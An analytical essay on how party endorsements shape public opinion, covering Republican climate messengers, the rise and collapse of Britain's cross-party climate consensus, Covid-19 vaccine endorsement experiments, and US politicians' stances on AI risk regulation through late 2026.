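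Van Boven and colleagues also asked whether people would email their representative in support of the policy. When Republicans proposed it, 30 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans said they would. A Republican sponsor could therefore expect much of his encouragement to come from Democrats, who are unlikely to vote in his primary.

Politicians may also overestimate the danger. Participants in the 2014 survey guessed that Republicans would rate a Democratic climate policy at −0.82, but the average was close to zero. They were even further off about Democrats, whom they expected to be neutral toward a Republican policy that Democrats actually supported. Inglis said that nobody asked a question when he gave a talk to Republicans in Utah. He thought this was because "a loudmouth in the crowd" would attack anyone who seemed to agree. In private, people told him that something had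 to be done.

People who expected more opposition from their own party were less supportive themselves, and Van Boven and colleagues infer that correcting overestimates of that opposition would raise support. Van Boven and Sherman acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. The correlation may arise because people guess what other Republicans think from their own views. A politician who fears vocal opponents of climate action within the party is also not necessarily making a mistake, because those opponents vote in primaries and may have friends who donate.

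In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans are persuasive on the subject partly because voters give extra weight to statements that might harm the speaker. Cohen's students similarly gave more credit to proposals that went against their sponsors' reputation. If this explanation is right, the most convincing Republicans would be those with the most to lose, who also have the best reasons to refuse when asked to be messengers.

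None of the four people in Goldberg's videos held elected office, so they had less to lose than a sitting member of Congress. Their apparent success suggests that a messenger can be persuasive without currently risking a career. Former officials, officers and religious leaders may be easier to recruit and less likely to recant. But they can't vote for a bill, and a Republican senator who agrees with them still has to face a primary.

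### Whether the effects lasted

No one has shown that these effects last. Van Boven and colleagues and Benegal and Scruggs questioned people immediately after they read the material. Goldberg's team surveyed people after the month of advertising ended and did not follow up later. The extra concern that Howell found among viewers of a British climate film soon faded. Republicans who saw a few short videos would presumably keep hearing the opposite view from their own party.

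Repetition might make the effects last, but messengers have to keep saying the same thing. McCain did so for most of a decade, then stopped just when his nomination gave him his largest Republican audience.

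## Britain's cross-party agreement on climate and its breakdown

Leaders on both sides of British politics once agreed about climate policy, as American leaders briefly came close to doing in 2008. The Conservatives, Britain's main party of the right, supported legally binding emissions cuts from 2006 until 2025, both in opposition and in government.

The first British leader to make climate change a political subject was also a Conservative. In September 1988 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, a former chemist, warned about global warming at a dinner of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Her staff had expected television crews to bring lights, but none came, so she read her *Speech to the Royal Society (climate change)* by candlelight. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988*, she was looking for issues that voters would care about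 once economic problems had receded. She spoke on the subject again at the United Nations in 1989. The Center for Climate & Security's *Margaret Thatcher on Climate and Environmental Risks* (2013) notes that her government's policies did not always match her words and that her public views changed later in life.

### How the Climate Change Act passed

In 2005 two campaigners at Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, drafted a bill to make the government cut emissions. Three members of Parliament (MPs), one from each of the main parties, introduced it that July, and 412 MPs eventually backed the campaign, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025). Tony Blair's Labour government thought a new law was unnecessary.

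David Cameron became Conservative leader that December, after the party had lost three elections in a row. He used the environment to soften the party's image. The Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target* (2025) describes how he soon hugged a husky on a trip to the Arctic. In September 2006 he published his own draft climate bill, and the next month he asked Blair in Parliament, "Are we getting a bill: yes or no?" A former aide to David Miliband, the environment secretary, remembers him saying that Labour could not be the only major party against a bill. The government announced a bill in November.

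This was the competition between parties that Gore said he wanted in the United States. It worked in Britain because Cameron expected to gain from it. McCain, by contrast, had to win over a party whose president opposed mandatory cuts.

In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the Climate Change Act, including 263 from Labour and 131 Conservatives. Only five Conservatives opposed it, including the tellers who counted the votes, according to DeSmog's *Here's Why MP Peter Lilley Voted Against the Climate Change Act*.

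The Act set a legally binding target for 2050, at first an 80 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels. Ministers must also set carbon budgets, which limit total emissions over five-year periods, 12 years ahead. A government therefore usually sets limits for its successors, which may come from another party. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports on progress. Ministers must respond to its advice but don't have to follow it, and they choose the policies. But they need a plan that could meet the targets, and the High Court ruled Conservative governments' plans unlawful in 2022 and 2024.

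In 2019 Theresa May, another Conservative prime minister, raised the 2050 target to net zero, meaning Britain would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emitted. By then the parties barely argued about the subject. ECIU's *Analysis* reports that the 2021 carbon budget went through a small committee without a full debate in the House of Commons.

### The party gap in Britain

Around the 2024 general election, 76 percent of Labour voters and 61 percent of Conservative voters told More in Common, a research group that studies social division, that they were worried about climate change. This 15-point gap, 16 years after the Climate Change Act, was smaller than the American gap in 2006, the year Gore's film came out. The closest American question is Gallup's on whether people worry at least a fair amount, and the parties were already 24 points apart on it that year.

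The British gap on policy has since grown. The first two rows of this table come from More in Common's *Is Britain’s climate consensus under threat?* (2025). The third comes from King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* (2026), a survey of 4,027 people.

| Percent of each party's voters | Labour | Conservative | Reform UK | Labour–Conservative gap |
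|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the 2050 target, April 2024 | 73 | 65 | – | 8 |
| Support the 2050 target, June 2025 | 65 | 41 | – | 24 |
| Want net zero by 2050 or sooner, August 2025 | 79 | 53 | 26 | 26 |

Reform UK is a populist party to the right of the Conservatives. The 53-point gap between its voters and Labour's is close to the 56-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the US government is doing too little about climate change, though the questions are very different.

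People in Britain disagree more about climate policy than about whether warming is a problem. More in Common's *Local and Devolved Elections Climate Report* (2026) found that Reform supporters were more likely to be worried about climate change than not, but about two-thirds of them opposed climate initiatives. In the King's College London survey, 69 percent of people in Britain thought human activity was causing climate change, compared with 58 percent in the United States.

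### How the agreement ended

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak began the Conservative retreat in September 2023. He delayed a ban on new gasoline and diesel cars by five years and relaxed plans to phase out gas boilers, but he kept the 2050 target. Public First (2023) found that voters broadly supported the changes but became less likely to believe the government's other promises. The changes did not help him at the election the following July, which Labour won easily. According to More in Common, very few voters gave him credit for the delay, and voters ranked it among his ten biggest mistakes.

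Reform UK, led by Nigel Farage, took about 14 percent of the vote in 2024 and was leading the polls by the autumn of 2025. It promised to "ditch net-zero," and Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) lists 45 false or misleading claims it has made about climate and energy. But in More in Common's 2025 polling, only 12 percent of its supporters said its net zero policies had drawn them to the party, while four in five cited its immigration policies.

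Kemi Badenoch, who became Conservative leader after the election defeat, said in March 2025 that Britain could not reach net zero by 2050 without going bankrupt. Evans (2025), in *Factcheck*, wrote that she had "shattered the political consensus on climate change." On October 2 she promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) blamed the Act for high energy bills and said it forced ministers to adopt harmful policies, though the Act lets ministers choose the policies. Badenoch also called it "Labour's law," despite Cameron's part in it. May called the repeal plan a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded ‘catastrophic mistake’ by May*).

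On June 24, 2026, the House of Commons approved the next carbon budget by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records 85 Conservatives against it and none in favor. All six Reform MPs who voted also opposed it. At least four of them were former Conservative MPs, including Robert Jenrick, the runner-up to Badenoch in the leadership contest.

The Act was still in force in December 2026, under a Labour government led by Andy Burnham. Badenoch says that climate change is real, and in October she promised to support renewables and nuclear power as well as more drilling for fossil fuels (Holder, 2026, *'Energy is growth'*). But she now requires prospective Conservative candidates to commit to scrapping the 2050 target, according to a hostile blog post, *Kemi Badenoch is a climate denier* (Bright, 2026). The next election is due by August 2029. YouGov's *Voting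 intention, 15-16 November 2026* (2026) put the Conservatives and Reform on a combined 44 percent and Labour on 27.

### Whether Conservative voters followed their leaders

If voters take their views from party leaders, Conservative voters should have turned against net zero after their leaders did. The polls mostly fit this prediction. Seven months after Sunak retreated on climate policy but kept the 2050 target, 65 percent of Conservative voters still supported the target. Three months after Badenoch rejected it, only 41 percent did.

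The best evidence on timing comes from Persuasion UK's *Opposition and apathy* (2026), which drew on eight rounds of polling of MPs and the public between October 2022 and October 2025. It found that politicians and the media had become sharply polarized since 2022, especially on the center-right, and that support then softened among right-leaning voters. The research was for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank that wants stronger climate policy and has a reason to blame politicians rather than voters. But other polls also suggest that Conservative politicians had moved further than their supporters. In spring 2025, 54 percent of Conservative voters backed the net zero target, according to ECIU's *Poll shows confusion among MPs over net zero*, compared with 40 percent of Conservative MPs in ECIU's *Confusion among MPs over net zero*. The MP survey covered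 only 108 members from all parties, so the 40 percent figure probably rests on about 20 people.

IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) argues that where opinion has shifted, people more likely changed party than changed their minds about net zero. Such sorting can't easily explain the 24-point drop in support among Conservatives, though. The Conservatives who left for Reform were presumably the more skeptical ones, so their departure should have raised support for net zero among those who stayed.

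Public concern had also begun to fall before Badenoch spoke. In the King's College London surveys, the share of people at least fairly worried about climate change fell from 83 percent in 2021 to 77 percent in April 2024 and 72 percent in August 2025. MHP Group's *UK public support for net zero has fallen since COP26* (2023) reported falling support and a divide between left and right only six days after Sunak's announcement, too soon for him to have caused much of either. High energy prices and the cost of living are more likely causes, since they affected voters of every party.

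Signs of division had appeared earlier, while Conservative leaders still supported the Act. In British Election Study data from 2016, Conservative supporters who paid more attention to politics were less likely to believe in human-caused climate change, while attentive Labour supporters were more likely to. Tesler found this pattern most clearly in the United States. Attentive British voters may have been taking cues from skeptical newspapers or less prominent Conservatives.

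Badenoch and her colleagues may have believed they were following voters. According to IPPR, Conservative MPs underestimated public support for net zero by about 18 points. They could also see Reform taking support from their party, even if few of Reform's supporters had joined over climate policy. Such behavior would fit Zaller's later view that politicians often choose positions by guessing what voters will punish.

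The change of government makes the result harder to interpret. When 65 percent of Conservative voters supported the target in April 2024, a Conservative prime minister was responsible for meeting it. By June 2025 that responsibility had passed to Ed Miliband, Labour's energy secretary and a former party leader. Newspaper editorials attacked him and his net zero commitments more often in the first four months of 2025 than in all of 2024, according to Utility Week. Some Conservatives may have been reacting against Labour rather than following Badenoch. A poll from early 2025, after Labour took office but before Badenoch's March speech, could help separate these explanations, but only if it used the same question.

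Conservative leaders are important in both explanations. If their voters followed them, the leaders influenced opinion directly. If the voters reacted against Miliband, the consensus cue experiment in the United States suggests that Conservative leaders might have prevented that reaction by supporting the target.

### Other reasons for Britain's smaller gap

The two countries also differ in how much they depend on fossil fuels. Britain depends on them less, which tends to go with a narrower partisan divide on climate. It had closed most of its coal mines by the time the Climate Change Act passed, so few Conservative MPs had miners or mine owners to protect. This probably made it easier for the parties to agree, but it doesn't explain why they stopped agreeing, because the fossil fuel industry did not suddenly become more important to Britain after 2022.

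Britain's party system makes its partisan gap on climate look smaller than it is. An American who strongly opposes climate policy usually has to vote Republican, but a British voter with the same view can leave the Conservatives for Reform. If 2024 Conservative and Reform voters are counted together, about 55 percent were worried about climate change that year. Combining them widens the gap with Labour from 15 points to 21, which is still below the American figure for 2006. It also widens the August 2025 gap on reaching net zero by 2050 from 26 points to 36.

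British leaders also have more control over their MPs. Primary voters removed Bob Inglis, whereas British party leaders can stop someone from standing for the party. This helped Cameron bring almost all his MPs with him in 2008, though some must have had doubts. It may also have helped Badenoch in 2026, when no Conservative voted for the carbon budget. An agreement that depends on party discipline can therefore look stronger than it is, since a new leader can end it quickly.

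The media probably mattered too, but their role is hard to separate from that of politicians. Britain had no close equivalent of Fox News until GB News started broadcasting in 2021. DeSmog counted almost 1,000 attacks on climate policy or science on the channel around the 2024 election, according to Utility Week. IPPR found that online news coverage in 2025 was more than two and a half times as negative about net zero as the public was. Hostile coverage grew while Conservative politicians were turning against the target, and each could have encouraged the other. But parts of the British press had been skeptical since soon after the Act passed, and in April 2024 Labour and Conservative voters were still only 8 points apart on the target.

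## Party endorsements of Covid-19 vaccines and policies

Americans divided over Covid-19 within months, whereas British voters took more than fifteen years to divide over the Climate Change Act. In March 2020, roughly 85 percent of people in both parties trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. In a May 2020 poll cited in *Political Identity Over Personal Impact*, 97 percent of Democrats but only 39 percent of Republicans were significantly worried about the virus. By October 2021, 91 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans had received a vaccination, according to *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). Party now predicts whether an American has had a Covid-19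 vaccine better than education, race or health insurance does, as *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making* notes.

The parties have also moved apart on other vaccines, though much less. In a poll by the health research organization KFF (2026), 79 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were confident that Covid-19 vaccines are safe for children, a gap of 51 points. The gap was 30 points for flu vaccines and 24 for hepatitis B vaccines. In a late 2025 survey, 92 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans said the benefits of the long-established measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweighed its risks, a gap of only 14 points (CIDRAP, *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides*). Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) reports that Republican support for requiring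 vaccines in schools was still falling. In October 2026, 72 percent of Americans surveyed by Gallup said childhood vaccination was extremely or very important, up from 69 percent two years earlier but well below the 84 percent of 2019 (Walker 2026, *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers*).

The partisan gap is widest for the Covid-19 vaccine, which was newer than the other vaccines when politicians began arguing about it. Researchers could test the effect of endorsements while voters were still forming their opinions. They could also count vaccinations, whereas most of the climate experiments recorded only what people said.

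### Endorsements from each party

In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink and colleagues (2021) ran a survey experiment with 1,480 participants soon after Joe Biden became president. They showed unvaccinated Republicans either a vaccine endorsement by Republican leaders, one by Democratic leaders, or neutral material.

Republicans who saw Republican leaders endorse the vaccine reported intentions to vaccinate 5.7 percent higher than those who saw neutral material and 7 percent higher than those who saw the Democratic endorsement. They were also more likely to think that Republican politicians wanted them to get vaccinated, and this belief statistically accounted for the effect. The Democratic endorsement lowered intentions by only about 1 percent compared with the neutral material, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it did make Republicans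 view the vaccine more negatively and made them less willing to encourage others to get it.

This looks like a mild backlash, which affected what Republicans thought of the vaccine more than what they planned to do. That could still matter, because a person who stops recommending a vaccine to friends may do more damage than one who merely stays undecided. The main limit is that Pink and colleagues measured intentions right after people had seen the messages, and it is easier to tell a survey that you will "probably" get vaccinated than to book an appointment.

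Two smaller tests of Trump's endorsement gave mixed results. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) divided 387 unvaccinated Trump voters into three groups. One group watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, another watched a public health expert give five facts about it, and the third was a control group. Those who saw Trump were 85 percent more likely than the control group to say yes, as opposed to no, when asked whether they would get vaccinated. The expert video made no clear difference. These results contradicted advice from focus groups, which had suggested keeping politics out of vaccine messages. But each group had only about 130 people, so the size of Trump's effect is very uncertain. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* reported a trial in April 2021 that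 found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. By then half of American adults had started vaccination, so the people left to recruit were harder to persuade.

Trump's endorsement had a different effect when the audience included Democrats. In October 2020, a few weeks before the presidential election, researchers told some Americans that Trump endorsed a future vaccine. About two-thirds of people who heard no endorsement planned to get it. According to *Endorsements vs. information* (2025), Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9 percentage points and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised it by 5.5 points, with no detectable difference between the parties. When people heard that both men endorsed the vaccine, Fauci's endorsement canceled out the drop caused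 by Trump's.

The vaccine did not exist yet, so a Democrat could reasonably wonder whether Trump was rushing it to win an election. This fits the earlier suggestion that backlash is most likely when voters know little about a proposal and a lot about its promoter. *Partisanship, Messaging, And The COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that the party gap in intentions to vaccinate narrowed between May and October 2020 while the gap on masks widened. Suspicion of Trump's motives may help explain this.

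A party leader is useful mainly for reaching that party's voters. Robertson and colleagues got encouraging results when they tested Trump as a messenger only on people who had voted for him. The October 2020 experiment tested him on everyone and found that he did harm.

### An advertisement made from Trump's endorsement

Larsen and colleagues tested whether Trump's endorsement could change behavior. They edited news clips into a 27-second advertisement and paid to run it before YouTube videos from October 14 to 31, 2021. In a Fox News interview from that March, Trump said he would recommend the vaccine "to a lot of people that don't want to get it" and that many of them had voted for him. A news anchor mentioned Trump's endorsement in the first three seconds of the advertisement, and viewers could not skip it until five seconds had passed, so even those who skipped it had heard about the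 endorsement.

The researchers chose counties where less than half the population was fully vaccinated. They left out Texas, because of gaps in its data, and counties with more than a million people. They randomly assigned 1,083 counties to get the advertisement and 1,085 not to. Some counties reported no vaccination data, so the analysis covered 1,014 counties assigned to get the advertisement and 1,018 assigned not to. The campaign cost just under $100,000 and reached about 6 million people, who saw the advertisement about twice each on average.

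Larsen and colleagues compared the change in vaccinations in the two groups of counties, much as Jacobsen had done with carbon offsets and Gore's film. They also adjusted for population, because the number of vaccinations rises faster in bigger counties. They found an extra 103 first doses in the average county that got the advertisement, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly $1 of advertising per vaccination. For comparison, they cite a Swedish trial of cash payments that cost $24 per vaccination.

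The uncertainty is large. If the advertisement had done nothing, chance would still produce an increase at least this big about one time in ten. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. When the researchers measured the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the estimate was smaller and even less certain. Another reason for caution is that they had not planned to adjust for population. They disclose that they added the adjustment after the campaign, when they realized how much it mattered.

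Their one-in-ten figure also counts only increases, since they thought it implausible that the advertisement would put anyone off vaccination. If decreases count too, chance would produce a result this large about one time in five. The October 2020 experiment suggests that Trump's endorsement can put people off. But by October 2021 nearly all Democrats were already vaccinated, so few people were left who would refuse a vaccine because Trump recommended it.

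The estimate is also suspiciously high. It implies one extra vaccination for every 58 people who saw the advertisement, including those already vaccinated. Viewers watched to the end in only 12 percent of showings. Larsen and colleagues cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on political campaigning in which the average effect on voters was zero. The advertisement may well have increased vaccinations, but probably by less than the estimate.

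Any effect seems to have come from counties where Trump was popular but not overwhelmingly so. In counties where he had won less than 69.4 percent of the vote in 2016, the estimated effect was 259 vaccinations larger than in counties where he had won more. The average effect was only 103 vaccinations, which implies roughly no effect in the strongest Trump counties. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people there may have faced more pressure from neighbors who opposed the vaccine. Or the counties with less Trump support may have had more persuadable people of every political view. Vaccination records don't include party, so nobody knows how many of the extra doses went to Republicans.

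The experiment also did not test a rival advertisement. A doctor or a country singer might have done just as well for the same money, and Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that they may simply have made a good advertisement. The experiment is still the best attempt to measure whether an in-party cue changes what people do, and the results indicate that it probably does, somewhat. None of the experiments with Republican climate messengers produced evidence this strong about behavior.

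### The same policies from different sponsors

Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, tested a wider range of messengers. In August 2020 they surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Each person read either a plan that put public health first and included an 18-month lockdown, or one that put economic recovery first, with fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown. The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts, including the World Health Organization.

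People rated the plans from −3 to +3. The average rating was 1.00 when politicians from their own side proposed the plan, 0.99 when experts did, 0.93 when a bipartisan coalition did, and 0.66 when the other side's politicians did. Plans from the coalition were therefore rated about as highly as plans from a voter's own side alone. This matters for anyone hoping to build such a coalition, because including opposing politicians could have lowered ratings among voters on both sides.

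Flores and colleagues did not test a plan without a sponsor, so they can't say for certain whether the other side's politicians lowered support or the other sponsors raised it. But plans from three very different sponsors got almost the same rating, and only the plan from the other side's politicians was rated lower. The simplest explanation is that the out-party cue lowered support. This agrees with Nicholson's experiments on presidential candidates, where the in-party cue had no measurable effect, but not with Pink and colleagues, whose Republicans responded more to their own leaders.

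The content of the plans influenced people's ratings more than the sponsors did. People rated the health plan 0.77 points higher than the economic one, more than twice the difference between plans backed by their own side's politicians and plans backed by the other side's. Cohen's students had paid almost no attention to the content of a welfare plan. Content may have mattered more here because a lockdown affects people's own lives.

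Party cues were not unusually divisive in the United States. They divided people most in Sweden and Italy and hardly at all in Britain. Britain's Labour opposition supported much of the Conservative government's approach to the pandemic at the time, which may have made it harder for voters to believe that the two parties disagreed.

Between October 30 and November 15, 2020, the researchers questioned 2,463 of the same Americans about sharing vaccines with other countries. The sponsors were Biden and Democratic policymakers, Trump and Republican policymakers, both groups, or experts.

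| Average support, −3 to +3 | Democrats propose | Republicans propose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic respondents | 1.13 | −0.15 |
| Republican respondents | −0.05 | 1.36 |

In this experiment, changing the sponsor moved support within each party by about 1.3 points, roughly four times the effect in the seven countries. Support averaged 0.96 when the coalition or the experts proposed the plan and 0.49 when one party did. The effect may have been larger because most people had no opinion about international vaccine distribution, or because the survey took place around a presidential election. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

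In both surveys, people reported their feelings about politicians and experts before they read the plan. Reminding them how much they disliked the other side could have made the cues look more powerful than they normally are. As in the climate experiments, the coalition was hypothetical.

### Experts as messengers

Experts were least persuasive to the people public health officials most needed to reach, so relying on experts was not an easy way to avoid party cues. Larsen and colleagues asked unvaccinated Republicans which sources of vaccine advice they had a great deal of confidence in.

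| Percent with a great deal of confidence in | March–April 2021 | August–September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 39 | 40 |
| Their own doctor | 35 | 23 |
| The scientific community | 16 | 11 |
| Anthony Fauci | 14 | 11 |
| Joe Biden | 10 | 8 |

The figure for doctors could have declined without anyone losing trust in their own doctor, because Republicans who trusted theirs were probably more likely to get vaccinated over the summer and so drop out of the second survey. For the same reason, the table describes a shrinking group of unvaccinated Republicans, not Republicans in general. In 2020, Flores and colleagues surveyed conservatives of every kind and found them almost as willing as liberals to support an expert's plan.

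Other experiments weakly support the pattern in the table. In *Partisanship, Messaging, And The COVID-19 Vaccine*, scientific messages worked much better than partisan ones among Democrats in October 2020 but had no significant effect on Republicans. The April 2021 trial found weak evidence that Fauci was especially unconvincing to conservatives, whereas six months earlier his endorsement had worked about equally well in both parties. The two experiments differed in many ways, but the contrast is consistent with Fauci having become a partisan figure after a year of constant television appearances and attacks by Republican politicians.

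Members of each party have trusted the CDC less when the other party held the presidency. The share of Democrats who trusted it for information about vaccines fell from 88 percent in September 2023, under Biden, to 55 percent in January 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. In between, Trump returned to office and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, his health secretary. KFF found that trust among Republicans rose after the change of administration, reaching 51 percent in April 2025. It then slipped to 43 percent by January 2026.

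Democrats may have been doing more than following a cue. The administration had cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children, which gave people who trusted the old advice good reason to doubt the new. In a spring 2026 poll, 68 percent of Americans thought leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026)). The party gap in trust shrank from about 19 points in April 2025 to 12 in January 2026 because Democrats lost trust faster than Republicans. The smaller gap is not much help, since only about half of either party believes the messenger.

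An expert body that answers to the president can therefore easily lose its standing as a nonpartisan messenger. State and local health agencies kept more of the public's trust. In the same spring 2026 poll, 70 percent of respondents trusted recommendations from their local agency, 66 percent trusted their state agency's, and 50 percent trusted the CDC's.

### When Trump's supporters booed

Trump was probably the best messenger available for unvaccinated Republicans, but he did little to publicize his support for the vaccine after leaving office. His supporters gave him some reason to keep quiet. When he recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama on August 21, 2021, part of the crowd booed, the Washington Examiner reported. That December he appeared in Dallas with the former Fox News host Bill O'Reilly, who asked whether he had received a booster shot. People booed again when he said yes,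 according to the Associated Press' *Trump reveals he got COVID-19 booster shot to a booing crowd*, although he hadn't recommended a booster. Trump waved the boos away and said they came from "a very tiny group."

Trump may have been right about the numbers, since most Republicans were vaccinated by then and people who go to a rally or buy a ticket to hear a former president are not typical of his voters. But politicians hear from these people more than from anyone else. Similarly, Bob Inglis said that one loud opponent at his climate talks could keep everyone else quiet. Trump was far more secure in his party than Inglis had ever been, but his supporters still objected publicly when he contradicted their beliefs.

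The boos at the Alabama rally can't fully explain Trump's silence about the vaccine afterwards, because he had said little about it in the months before. They fit Zaller's later view that leaders often follow their voters. They also fit the advertising experiment, in which Trump's endorsement seemed to have the least effect in the counties where he was most popular. By the autumn of 2021, many people in those counties had already decided against the vaccine, and many had heard Republican politicians and Fox News hosts question it, so a single endorsement from Trump was less likely to persuade them.

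Larsen and colleagues got around Trump's reluctance by using footage he had already recorded. This is easier than persuading a politician to campaign, and the politician can't back out. But the value of the footage depends on what the politician does next. In the autumn of 2026, Trump issued an executive order that called for changes to childhood vaccine recommendations, including splitting the measles, mumps and rubella shot into three separate vaccines. In a poll published soon afterward, KFF found that about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children.

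## Which politicians speak for AI risk in the United States

Party leaders had said little about AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so other politicians had few cues to follow. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before the release, and a similar number in 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16.

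The parties moved apart on climate change as the issue became better known, but these officials moved closer together on AI. Democrats and Republicans also expected similar benefits and harms from AI, though like British voters on climate, they disagreed more about what to do. Democrats were more willing to support most of the policies in the survey, including rules to make sure AI systems are safe. The second survey ended in June 2023, a few months before President Biden made AI safety one of his administration's policies.

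### Biden's order and the Senate's 99–1 vote

Biden's executive order of October 2023 set new standards for AI safety and security and included protections for workers and consumers. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later, he signed his own order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas."

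Few voters would have noticed when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, since he revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day. But a Republican who knew only that a Democratic president had signed the order and a Republican president had revoked it would have had clear party cues.

Not all Republicans in Congress followed Trump's lead. In 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state laws with a federal law or order is called preemption. Trump's advisers wanted the provision, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment.

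The vote makes senators look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for preemption, voted to remove it once he saw he had lost. Many Republicans were defending states' rights, or state laws that protect children and musicians, and were not especially worried about AI risk. Still, the vote is evidence that Republican senators would oppose the White House on AI when they had other reasons to. Trump returned to preemption that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

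### Trump's words and his administration's actions

Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary review of the most advanced AI models. It let companies give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but it gave the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished its testing framework in August without publishing it.

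In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. The heads of both companies, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for more government oversight, as did Elon Musk. Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). The next day he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX," no different from the Russia investigation or his impeachments. He also called himself "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*).

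Two weeks later, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of the main AI companies. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes it as a safety pact. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to write a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

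In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December, companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

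Trump's request for safety auditors suggests that he doesn't think AI risk is entirely invented. But calling it a "hoax" gives voters a much clearer cue than setting a deadline for hiring auditors, and many more of them have probably heard the word. He was similarly inconsistent on Covid-19 vaccines, which he endorsed but rarely promoted.

### Republicans who want regulation

Josh Hawley of Missouri has the longest record of any prominent Republican on AI risk. In September 2023, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop the most advanced AI. Two years later, they introduced a bill to create a federal program that would assess and monitor AI systems. In September 2026, around the time of Trump's "hoax" post, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender,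 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Other Republicans proposed narrower measures. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Nathaniel Moran of Texas and the California Democrat Ted Lieu wrote a bill that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" so that a human can shut them down. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a kill switch bill of his own.

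In Michigan, Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers wrote that "we must slow down development of AI" so the government could catch up. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, had called for a pause a few days earlier. Michigan voters therefore heard nearly the same message from both parties' candidates, although Trump, an ally of Rogers, was telling them the opposite.

This is more support than John McCain had for his climate bills, which never won more than six Republican votes. McCain's party leaders also opposed him, while Thune led the Senate Republicans. But McCain's six supporters had to vote in public, and most of these Republicans haven't yet had to. The Climate Solutions Caucus also looked stronger before its Republican members faced a vote on carbon taxes.

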